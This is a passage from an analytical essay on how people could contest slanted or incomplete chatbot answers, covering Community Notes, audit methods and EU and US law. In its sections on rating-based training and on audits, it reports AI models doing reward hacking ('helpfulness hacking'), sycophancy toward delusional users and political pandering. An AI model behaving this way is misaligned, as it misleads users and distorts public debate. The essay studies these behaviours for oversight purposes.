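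Grok's public replies on X are the closest existing case. X's help page, *About Community Notes on X*, says contributors can leave notes on any post, and Grok's replies are posts. However, notes rarely appear on replies. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only one of the 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check. This is only indirect evidence about Grok's own replies, but none of the studies discussed here reports a displayed note on a Grok reply. Wack and Warren also cite *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), which found that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences. That would make it hard to gather enough ratings for a note to be displayed.

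Notes on Grok's answers would also create a conflict of interest. The Community Writer drafts its notes with two Grok models, so the same family of models could write both an answer and most of the notes about it. If a model left the ring road out of its answer, it might leave it out of the note too. Human raters can reject a bad note, but they can't fill this gap because they only rate notes that have already been written.

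Notes would be easier to attach to an AI-written encyclopedia, because everyone who opens an entry reads the same text. A note on a Grokipedia entry could stay in place for months. But the researcher Renée DiResta found that Grokipedia had stopped updating its entries, Indicator reported. A note on an entry that is no longer updated would inform readers but never lead to a better entry. Notes are harder to attach to search summaries, because the text can change between two searches for the same words.

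For private chatbots, the most practical object is probably a recurring question. Suppose residents near the ring road ask a chatbot about the charge 50 times, and 46 of the answers omit the extra pollution there. The procedure could then run as follows:

1. The residents write a note giving the 4% forecast and linking to the city's study.
2. Raters see the note beside a sample of the 50 answers, so nobody has to publish a private conversation.
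3. If the note passes, the company stores it with the question.
4. When another user asks a similar question, the chatbot checks whether its answer already mentions the forecast, and shows the note if it does not.

This would remove the delay for everyone who asked after the note had passed. The last step is the difficult one, because the chatbot has to recognise a similar question. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) discuss the same problem for posts that repeat an earlier claim. They warn that attaching notes where people see no need for them could significantly undermine trust, and suggest letting users vote against the match separately from the note. The company would also have to repeat the sampling after each model update, since a new version might mention the ring road without the note.

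People who read an answer before a note was attached could also be told about the note. In July 2026, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* that Elon Musk had announced X would message users about notes, though X appeared to have a similar procedure already. A chatbot company could add the note to saved conversations. A resident who had read the congestion answer a week earlier would then find the ring-road forecast beneath it.

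### Notes, highlights and source labels across the web

A company might refuse to build any of this. Lloyd and colleagues point out that platforms build and run the existing systems, which gives them power over how those systems work. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes tools that could instead run in the reader's browser and cover the whole internet.

The first, "community notes for everything", would place a small card beside a questionable claim wherever it appeared. AI systems would write the notes and predict whether a broad range of readers would find them helpful, so that a card could appear before many people had rated it. Readers' actual reactions would then be used to check the predictions. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that covering a tweet-length text would cost between 1 and 10 cents. That is trivial for a post with thousands of readers, but the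 whole cost of covering a private chatbot answer would fall on one reader, and most answers are longer than a tweet.

Forethought's second tool would highlight misleading rhetoric. It would split a text into claims, look up the works it cites, and mark problems such as loaded language, selective quotation and buried assumptions. Running it on everything a person reads would be expensive. An hour of reading would take 3 million tokens, assuming 600 sentences and five 1,000-token model calls per sentence. Forethought priced this at $1 or more, and possibly hundreds of dollars with some models.

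A highlighter could flag the term "driving tax" as loaded, but it would mark much less in the congestion answer, where every sentence is accurate and calm. To detect that the answer omits the ring road, it would have to compare the answer with the city's study, as in the tally of eight findings described earlier.

Source labels are a simpler addition. Forethought's version, "provenance tracing", would let a reader trace any claim, including one in an AI answer, back to the original data and assumptions, with a reliability score for each source along the way. A chatbot could start with a short label beside each figure. The label for the 15% fall in traffic, for example, could read "Forecast by the city, which proposed the charge".

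This label would give the reader a reason to look for a second forecast. But like the citations in AI-Voyager, labels do not reveal omissions, and many readers may never open them.

Labels can also be slanted, because someone has to decide which sources count as reliable. For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests marking the dispute or letting users choose the sources they trust. If users choose the sources, supporters and opponents of the charge could see opposite labels on the same study.

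### Training models on the ratings

A note corrects an answer after the chatbot has written it. Ratings could also teach the chatbot to write better answers, which would help people who never read notes. Li and colleagues propose a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. One model learns to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a note. The system uses those predictions to calculate the note's expected helpfulness (*i*ₙ in the formula above), then trains a second model to write notes that score higher.

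X already has a related system, the Community Writer, which includes two Grok models. One had extra training on Community Notes data so that it would write notes people were likely to find helpful. Another model filters drafts, favouring notes that address a post's claims without adding opinion. That filter might work against complaints about framing, because a note about an omission concerns something the post never claimed.

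The method would pass the raters' weaknesses on to the model. Wu and colleagues found that raters of health notes often mistake fluent writing for accurate writing, so training could reward fluency. In the more serious version, which Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking", a model learns to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. They also expect a drift towards a bland, inoffensive style.

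Blandness would be a particular problem if a company used the method to train whole answers. On the road charge, the cautious answer recommending a one-year trial might get the highest predicted score, although few residents favour a trial. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that explore different framings. A company could likewise reward answers for coverage, so that the model could not score well just by avoiding objections.

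### Which complaints could both sides accept?

Bridging works by finding agreement, but people who dispute a frame often disagree about values. Even factual corrections can fail to win enough agreement. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, followed a rumour that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The rumour came from a screenshot taken during a one-minute lag in a results feed. County records and a federal prosecutor from the Trump administration both refuted it. Contributors wrote 60 notes on 29 posts, and 51 debunked the claim. None appeared, although the notes had plenty of ratings. DiResta concludes that partisan disagreement can amount to a veto.

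The designers of Community Notes accept this cost. Coleman argues that a note which one side considers biased will not inform that side, and may reduce trust in the whole system. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, provides some support for his concern about trust. It finds that people across the political spectrum seem to trust the notes that are shown. But his argument is weaker for a chatbot's answer about the road charge, because many of its readers will be undecided and could learn from a note that committed supporters of the charge had voted down.

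Some notes that complain about framing do get displayed. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of displayed notes on posts Grok had judged true dealt with framing, context, outdated information or minor details without disputing the main claim. That category is broad, and fewer than 2% of the posts Grok judged true had a displayed note. Still, the finding shows that people who usually disagree can sometimes agree that an accurate post needs context.

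Baxter says that notes on the most polarising subjects often succeed when they concern something objective, such as an old video that someone has presented as new. The same probably holds for complaints about the congestion answer:

| Complaint | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The city's study forecasts 4% more nitrogen dioxide along the ring road | Could pass | Anyone can check it, and it leaves readers to decide how much the rise matters |
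| The traffic forecast comes from the city, which proposed the charge | Could pass | It identifies an interest without disputing the figure |
| The charge would take about 7% of a low-paid driver's wage | Uncertain | The figure is correct, but supporters may reply that most low-paid workers travel by bus or train |
| The answer should have put fairness before traffic | Would probably fail | Raters would have to share a priority |

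A note that points out a true and relevant omission can still fail if raters think it isn't needed, which was the most common criticism of AI-written notes in R Street's data. Some complaints may also never reach the raters. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of 98,685 posts on which users had requested a note, found that contributors neglected the political content that requesters emphasised.

If supporters of the charge approve only the objections that weaken it least, a few mild notes will pass, and readers may mistake them for the strongest case against it.

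Using a single number for each person's viewpoint can also hide local disagreements. Suppose the algorithm has learned these numbers mostly from arguments about national politics. Drivers from the left and the right might then agree on a note attacking the charge, and the algorithm would treat their agreement as bridging. Bus passengers and parents near the schools might all object, but their objections would count for less if they were few. A system for local questions would need to learn which people disagree about those questions.

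A company could avoid the veto by displaying two clearly labelled groups of notes, one that both sides accept and another with the best-rated objections from each side. Readers would then see the fairness complaint as well as the ring-road forecast. But bridging would not protect the second group against a large, organised faction.

### Organised raters

That protection is still incomplete, especially against groups that want to hide a note. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during Britain's 2024 election. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on posts they wanted to protect. An unusually high share of notes then disappeared from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. Indicator could not establish who ran the five accounts, and some of their objections to the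 notes were correct.

Columbia Journalism Review reports a more open attempt, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against a note on one of the channel owner's X posts. The note had gained helpful status about three hours after its author proposed it, and lost that status about a day after the appeal. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but does not prove it, because other people were rating the note too.

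Simulations give similar results. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Selvam and colleagues found that coordinated groups could also push some weak notes over the threshold, and X has since added defences against this.

A framing complaint would probably be easier to block than a factual correction. Raters have to ignore the evidence to vote against a note about a fake photograph, but they can plausibly call the ring-road note unnecessary. A campaign for the road charge could therefore organise its members to vote down every added consideration, and an outsider would struggle to tell their votes from honest disagreement.

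X publishes its notes and ratings, so outsiders can at least look for accounts that repeatedly vote together. If a chatbot company adopted notes without publishing the ratings, the ring-road residents could not tell whether ordinary readers had rejected their note or an organised group had blocked it.

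## What can outside auditors see?

Outsiders can inspect the ratings behind X's notes, but chatbot answers are in private conversations, so an outside auditor, such as a university team or a newsroom, has to find a way to collect them. The method determines which kinds of slant the audit can detect, and the cheapest method can misrepresent what people read.

### Six levels of access

Companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets an auditor's program send questions and receive answers without going through the chatbot. The auditor then tests something close to the bare model. The consumer product adds hidden system instructions, which the company places before each conversation, and often web search, safety filters and a memory of earlier chats. Any of these could change which considerations an answer includes.

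| Access | What it could reveal about the road charge | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Whether "driving tax" and "clean-air charge" lead to different answers over thousands of repetitions | Whatever the product adds |
| Consumer product, through test accounts | What a new user reads, including the web sources | The influence of a real user's history |
| Answers donated by users | Whether drivers and parents get different frames | Everyone who did not volunteer |
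| System instructions | Whether the company told the chatbot to present several views | How closely the model follows the instruction |
| Usage logs | How many residents asked, in what words, and how many answers omitted the ring road | Why the answers omitted it |
| Training choices | Whether the company rewarded short answers or cautious ones | What any particular resident read |

Outside auditors can often get the bare model, test accounts and answers donated by users without the company's help. For anything else, they usually need the company's cooperation or legal force. For example, OpenAI used its own usage data to estimate that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias, and outsiders cannot repeat the count.

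Knowing how a model was trained matters because its answers alone rarely reveal the cause of a slant. Elbouanani and colleagues trained their own models, so they could link a political advantage to the encyclopedia they had used as training text. An auditor who saw only the answers could have measured the advantage but not traced it to the encyclopedia.

### How the bare model differs from the product

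Researchers often test models directly through an API because they can do it on a huge scale. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a project that queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, using more than 12,000 prompts, and collected over 16 million responses. A dataset like this is good for tracking how models change during a campaign, but very few people read election news through an API.

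In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how much the difference matters. They held 14 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in ChatGPT and through the API. Another model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories or delusions, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT version also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the ChatGPT version behaved worse. An auditor therefore can't adjust API results by a fixed amount to estimate how ChatGPT behaves.

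The results also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 accessed through the API showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By early October, that ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name had not changed.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found a gap between API and chatbot results in newer systems too. They sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy. Average accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

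Auditors might try to reproduce a chatbot by extracting its system instructions and giving them to the underlying model through its API, as *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes. Wang and colleagues tried something similar with publicly circulated copies of the instructions. The copies changed some results but did not reliably close the gap between the API and the chatbot. They may have been incomplete or out of date, and companies generally do not reveal exactly which model version a chatbot uses.

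Neither study measured framing, so the size of the gap on a question like the road charge is unknown. But they show that auditors need to check API test results against the product before anyone treats them as evidence of what residents read.

### The Princeton audit

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, describes an audit that used participants' own accounts. The participants were 160 American ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, five states with competitive Senate races. The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections.

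Participants told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent the same questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news, whom to vote for and how tariffs had affected the country.

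Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each received all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

Two answers can differ in slant even under identical settings, and a simple comparison of one answer with memory and one without would count this ordinary variation as an effect of memory. The researchers therefore subtracted it:

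> Memory effect = average gap in slant between answers with and without memory − average gap between two answers under the same setting

Suppose a resident asks about the road charge four times, and a judge rates each answer from −3 (favours rejecting the charge) to +3 (favours introducing it). The ratings are invented.

| | First answer | Second answer | Gap within the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
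| Memory on | +1.0 | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory off | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |

There are four ways to pair an answer with memory and an answer without it. The gaps are 1.0, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0, which average 1.0. Subtracting the ordinary variation of 0.5 leaves a memory effect of 0.5 points.

This calculation ignores direction. To find out whether memory favours the user's own side, auditors have to keep the signs of the averages. The two answers with memory average +1.25 and the two without average +0.25, a shift of 1.0 towards introducing the charge. This shift favours the resident's side only if they support the charge.

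In the real audit, answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did (*p* < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. Memory also shifted answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party (*p* < 0.05), but the evidence for that direction is weaker than the evidence that memory changes the slant at all.

The project summarises the 0.12 figure as personalised answers containing "more partisan slant", but the calculation only measures how much the slant changes, and an answer can also change by moving towards the middle. In one of the project's examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices asked whom to vote for, and the answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. In another, the answer to a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy went from 0 to −3. Both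 changes are far larger than the average.

### Slant through emphasis

The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 ChatGPT answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The researchers also found no substantial difference in the sources or tone, and concluded that the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

This is partly an argument by elimination. A more direct test would list the considerations in each answer, as in the tally of the city's eight findings, and check which ones appeared only when memory was on. The audit found small structural differences: answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often (quoted in Tameez 2026, a Nieman Lab note on the audit). In a 300-word answer, a 3% cut is nine words, which could be a clause about the ring road.

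OpenAI objected that the forced-choice test of election races did not reflect ChatGPT. In that test, according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's model picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. The Princeton result supports the objection on explicit endorsements, though the two tests differed in their questions as well as their type of access. The Princeton audit still found some slant in ChatGPT answers that endorsed nobody.

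The Algorithms+Elections Project calls its analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. The two judges could also make the same mistakes about what counts as partisan. Human raters from both parties, like those in the study by Stray and colleagues, would be a useful check. A scale from Democratic to Republican also cannot measure a slant that both parties share.

Turning memory off does not produce a neutral answer. According to the project, models often still have access to the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. The audit therefore measures only the effect of memory, and the total effect of personalisation could be larger or smaller.

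A shift of 0.1 points in an answer will probably change very few opinions. Even Shu and colleagues' deliberately slanted summaries left readers only 0.31 points apart, on a different scale. Personalised slant also pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so its effects on an election would partly cancel out. The effect on debate could be worse, since each side would get slightly less reason to reconsider its views.

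Personalisation matters more for contestability. A user who switched memory off and asked again would mostly see ordinary variation between answers, and could not tell whether memory had changed the emphasis. Researchers found the pattern only by combining thousands of answers that nobody else could have compared.

### Simulated partisans

Real accounts contain whatever their owners have typed, so researchers cannot control how much ChatGPT knows about someone's politics. *AI Pandering* (2026) instead used language models to simulate users with different political outlooks, who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it from the conversation.

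The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to users with different politics and stated the same facts with different degrees of confidence. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest with users with extreme views.

These effects look much larger than those Princeton found, and the finding on sources seems to conflict with Princeton's. The most likely explanation is that the simulated users' chats contained more politics. Each simulated user had just spent several turns revealing a political outlook, while many of the 160 real users had probably talked to ChatGPT mostly about work, recipes and travel. The Princeton team also counted the sources behind answers to fixed questions, which is different from asking a chatbot to recommend news.

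Simulated users let auditors repeat a conversation while changing only one of the user's traits. For the road charge, an auditor could create two users who differ only in whether they drive to work. But a model playing a partisan may be more consistent and more talkative about politics than a person, so the 60% to 90% range is a poor estimate of how often real users experience this. Donated conversations are better for estimating how common a pattern is, while simulations are better for finding out what triggers it.

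### Sources that both versions share

An audit that compares two settings cannot find a slant present in both. If ChatGPT relied on the same partisan website with memory on and off, the memory effect would be zero.

In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, checked whether chatbots cite political websites that resemble local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard asked seven chatbots election questions involving 12 of these websites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers it examined, 48.2% cited at least one site of this kind, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

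ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 17 of 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok had the lowest, at 7 of 24 (29.2%). Small differences in the middle of the ranking, such as 13 answers for Copilot and 12 for Claude, are meaningless with so few answers.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks published much more often during the period, so the gap need not reflect a political preference in the models. Political groups can, however, influence answers cheaply by publishing a lot of material that chatbots can find. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported in October that ChatGPT was picking up similar sites of unknown origin in key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

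The 48.2% figure does not estimate the rate for ordinary election questions, because NewsGuard built its test around particular sites. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it benefits if people worry about sources. The missing labels are still a problem, because a reader who sees the name "The Alaska Independent" has no reason to suspect that a political organisation publishes it.

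Citations are also an incomplete guide to framing, since a neutral newspaper may supply all the facts in a one-sided answer. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a much larger audit with the same limit. The audit covered 151,872 answers from seven services and found large differences in accuracy between the services, and gaps between answers in English and Spanish. An auditor could reuse the answers to study emphasis, but would first have to decide which considerations to count.

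### What European law opens up

None of these audits had access to the companies' usage logs. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for internal data from very large platforms and search engines. The regulator can order the company to provide data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to public debate and elections. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure.

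The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security problem. Article 40 also gives qualifying researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, access to data that is already public on the service. This includes posts on a social network but not private chats.

For a long time it was unclear whether the act applied to chatbots. ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million. But lawyers disputed whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine, as Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains. The European Commission settled the matter on 31 August 2026 by designating ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and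 Roblox join the DSA big leagues* says OpenAI has to comply by January 2027.

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that talks. If a resident asks about the road charge and ChatGPT searches the web, the answer is probably covered. If ChatGPT answers from its training alone, it may not be, even though the two answers could look the same. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

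Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reports the Commission's view that the act could also cover other AI models when companies build them into services the Commission has already designated. Grok in X and the AI summaries in Google Search would be candidates. A separate chatbot app with fewer users would remain outside the act.

The drivers' charity would find it hard to use Article 40 on its own. It is not a research organisation, and a regulator might not consider one city's road charge a systemic risk. The charity would have a better chance if it partnered with a university studying how chatbots answer questions about local votes across Europe.

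### Testing without permission

Auditors who lack a legal right to data are limited by the companies' terms of service. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use prohibited automatically extracting ChatGPT's output. On a strict reading, that could cover a browser extension that sends questions and saves the replies, even with the account holder's consent.

Practical limits also slow auditors. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a provider's limit, partly to avoid bot detection. At that pace, running MIT's 12,000 prompts once would take ten days. A hundred questions about the road charge would fit into one afternoon, so these limits matter less for a local complaint than for continuous monitoring.

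Companies have used their terms of service against researchers before. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. Like the Princeton design, the project relied on people who chose to share what appeared on their own screens.

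In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting problems, and they would agree not to suspend those researchers' accounts. They could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, so that a company could not exclude its critics. The proposal concerns safety research in general, and would cover an audit of framing only if "harm" included slanted answers.

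Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict automated use. Competitors can copy a model by training on its answers, and their traffic may look much like an auditor's. A safe harbour for auditors therefore needs some way to identify them.

### Privacy, secrecy and tuning to the test

A company that knows who is testing its product can give testers better answers than everyone else. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* discusses this risk for social networks. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface, which they could not have found from the API alone. The paper proposes checking API data against the public interface, which works only if the company does not recognise the auditor on the public interface too. Answers donated from ordinary accounts make it much harder for a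 company to single out auditors.

A company can also tune its model to a published list of questions. It might mention the ring road in every answer about the fictional city's charge but leave the same omission in answers about other cities. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping some questions secret until the test is over and using new ones each time. This makes the result harder for an opponent to check during the audit, but the opponent can repeat the test once the questions are public.

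Privacy is the best reason to limit access to logs. Conversations can reveal illnesses, debts and family disputes, and removing names may not hide who wrote them. The Princeton team let participants read every answer and hide any part of it before sharing, then removed sensitive information with a separate tool. Letting participants hide passages is sensible, but they may hide the ones where memory affected the answer most.

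Auditors could answer many questions about framing without reading private conversations. A company could search its own logs and report how many answers about the road charge mentioned low wages, broken down by month. A regulator or an approved researcher would then check a small sample in a secure room. Without that check, outsiders would again have to trust the company's figure.

Trade secrecy is a weaker objection, and its strength depends on how much access auditors get. Anyone can already see a chatbot's answers by asking it questions. Details of training methods could help a competitor, but a written rule on how to treat contested questions reveals much less. Anthropic began publishing system instructions for its Claude chatbot in 2024, which suggests that a company can disclose them and stay in business. Published instructions would let the charity object to a specific rule, such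 as one that favours short answers, instead of guessing why something was left out.

Auditors would need continuous, or at least repeatable, access because an update may make an audit out of date, as the reversal in GPT-5's behaviour showed. If the charity persuaded a company in October to mention low wages, it would need to ask the same questions again in December, preferably from the user accounts of residents with different histories.

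## What rights does someone have to challenge a framing?

Suppose the drivers' charity has shown that a chatbot mentions low wages far less often when a question calls the road charge a "clean-air charge", and it now wants the company to respond. No general law in Europe or the United States requires the company to do so. Most existing rights cover either formal decisions or false statements about a particular person, and an answer that slants an issue by emphasising some true facts is neither.

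| Legal route | False statements | Formal decisions | Slant made of true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting personal data (EU) | Yes, about the person complaining | No | Only if data about that person is incomplete |
| Defamation | Yes, if they damage a reputation | No | Only if the true facts imply a false one |
| Right of reply (EU broadcasting law) | Yes, on television | No | No |
| Complaints under the Digital Services Act | If illegal or against the platform's rules | Yes, about moderation | Only if the platform's rules forbid it |
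| Explanations under the AI Act | No | Yes, for high-risk systems | No |

### Personal data and reputation

Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them. If a chatbot falsely tells residents that the charity's director has a fraud conviction, she can demand a correction. She cannot use Article 16 against the congestion answer because it does not describe any identifiable person.

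The same article lets people complete data that is incomplete for its purpose, for example by adding their own statement. Suppose the chatbot introduces the director as a former employee of a car maker. This is true, but she left after a year and has worked with low-paid families for the two decades since. She could argue that the description is incomplete, but she might lose, because the article does not define how full a description has to be and EU countries must balance data protection against freedom of expression.

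Users can also correct the information a chatbot has stored about them. If the system has wrongly recorded a resident as a supporter of the charge, the resident could have that changed, which might alter the emphasis of later answers.

The procedure for exercising the right may be a better model for contesting frames than the right itself. An organisation normally has one month to respond to a request. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell the person how to complain to a regulator or go to court. It can refuse requests that are clearly unfounded or excessive.

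Defamation law protects reputations. Truth is generally a defence, and most legal systems also protect opinions, but some courts accept claims of defamation by implication, in which a publisher arranges true facts to suggest something false. For example, an AI system might report that a charity's director met a car maker's lobbyist in March and that the charity attacked a road charge in April. If it left out that the charity had opposed the charge since January, readers could conclude that someone had bought the charity's opinion. The director could complain about the selection and emphasis, but she could win only because the selection implied a false fact about her.

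Low-paid drivers as a group usually could not sue for defamation, since a statement about thousands of people does not identify any one of them. Even a false statement about a named person may not be enough to win. In an early American case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist an answer falsely stating that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact.

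### The right of reply

A right of reply seems well suited to disputes over framing because it adds a second account without removing the first. Article 28 of the European Union's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2010), still in force, requires member states to provide a right of reply or an equivalent remedy for television broadcasts. Any person or organisation, whatever their nationality, can use the right if a programme has damaged their legitimate interests through "an assertion of incorrect facts". The broadcaster must transmit the reply within a reasonable time and in a manner that suits the original broadcast.

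The article covers only incorrect facts, which excludes most framing. If a television presenter read out the congestion answer, the charity could not demand airtime, because all three of its sentences are true. The article also does not cover chatbots.

National laws can go further. France's press law of 1881 lets anyone whom a newspaper names or identifies reply without first proving an error, so people can respond to a portrait that is accurate but unfair. The right still covers only people who appear in the text, so it would not help the residents beside the ring road, who object that the answer does not mention them.

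A television station can broadcast a reply to roughly the same viewers the following week, but a chatbot company would have to attach the reply to later answers to similar questions.

### European rules for platforms and AI

Articles 20 and 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act let people challenge a platform's moderation decisions, including a refusal to remove content they reported. The platform must give a reasoned decision. The user can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, but that body's decision is not binding.

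These two articles apply to online platforms. The Commission designated ChatGPT a search engine, so the articles do not cover its answers. They apply to X, where Grok's public replies are posts like any others. A resident could report a Grok reply about the road charge and appeal if X left it up. But the report would have to allege that the reply broke the law or X's rules, and omitting the ring road breaks neither.

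Under another part of the act, every service it covers, including ChatGPT's search, must have a contact point that does not rely solely on automated tools. Residents can therefore reach the company, but it has no duty to rule on what they write.

The act's rules for the largest services come closer to covering framing. According to Verfassungsblog, Articles 34 and 35 require these services to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to media pluralism and civic discourse. A consistent slant in answers about elections could count as such a risk. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its global turnover, but investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, so a decision would come long after the vote on the road charge. The person who first noticed the slant would not get an individual ruling.

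Search Engine Journal notes that designated services must also offer a version of their recommender systems without profiling. If that duty covers the use of memory in ChatGPT's search answers, European users will have a legal right to turn off one source of slant. The act defines a recommender system in terms of suggesting and ranking information, so it is unclear whether the definition includes writing a personalised answer.

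Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the city used such a system to decide who received a welfare benefit, a rejected applicant could ask what part the system had played. The right doesn't cover a resident who reads an AI system's answer about the road charge, because nobody has made a decision about that resident. The act's list of high-risk systems includes those intended to influence how people vote, but the right to an explanation would still require a decision about a person.

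### "Unbiased AI" in American government contracts

The United States has a rule that directly addresses slant, but only in AI that the federal government buys. Under the two "unbiased AI principles" in an executive order of July 2025, models should be truthful, and they should be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), gives federal agencies instructions for applying the order.

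The memorandum binds agencies, so it only indirectly obliges suppliers to provide a way to report slanted outputs. Whenever agencies invite bids for a language model, they must request an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model works and was tested, guidance for users, and a mechanism for users to send feedback on outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough for this feedback. By 11 March 2026, agencies also had to set up their own process for staff to report such outputs.

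Neither the supplier nor the agency has to reply to the person who reports an output, publish the report or change anything. Agencies need to update existing contracts only where practicable. The memorandum exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that complaints go to the vendor, which has a conflict of interest, and that other users never learn that they share a problem. This is a fair description of the vendor's inbox, but the agency's separate reporting process could bring the same complaint to the government. The public can use neither channel. Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for public oversight of AI, proposes a public reporting system instead.

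The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, took the next step. The first draft of its standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to set up formal channels through which "the Government" could give feedback, request changes and report concerns. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asked GSA to keep the provision and open it to affected communities and civil-society groups. That change would have let an American equivalent of the drivers' charity take part.

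The draft also allowed the government to test models for bias with its own benchmarks and keep the benchmarks secret. A supplier accused of bias might therefore have been unable to contest the test, much as the Idaho plaintiffs could not examine the formula used to cut their care budgets.

GSA issued the final clause in late September 2026, after two rounds of comments. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They have seven days to tell the government about a change that materially increases bias. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. Will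 does not mention the feedback channels, so it is unclear from this account whether the final clause keeps them.

The clause took effect on 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again. The OMB memorandum's requests for feedback mechanisms do not depend on the clause.

### What companies offer

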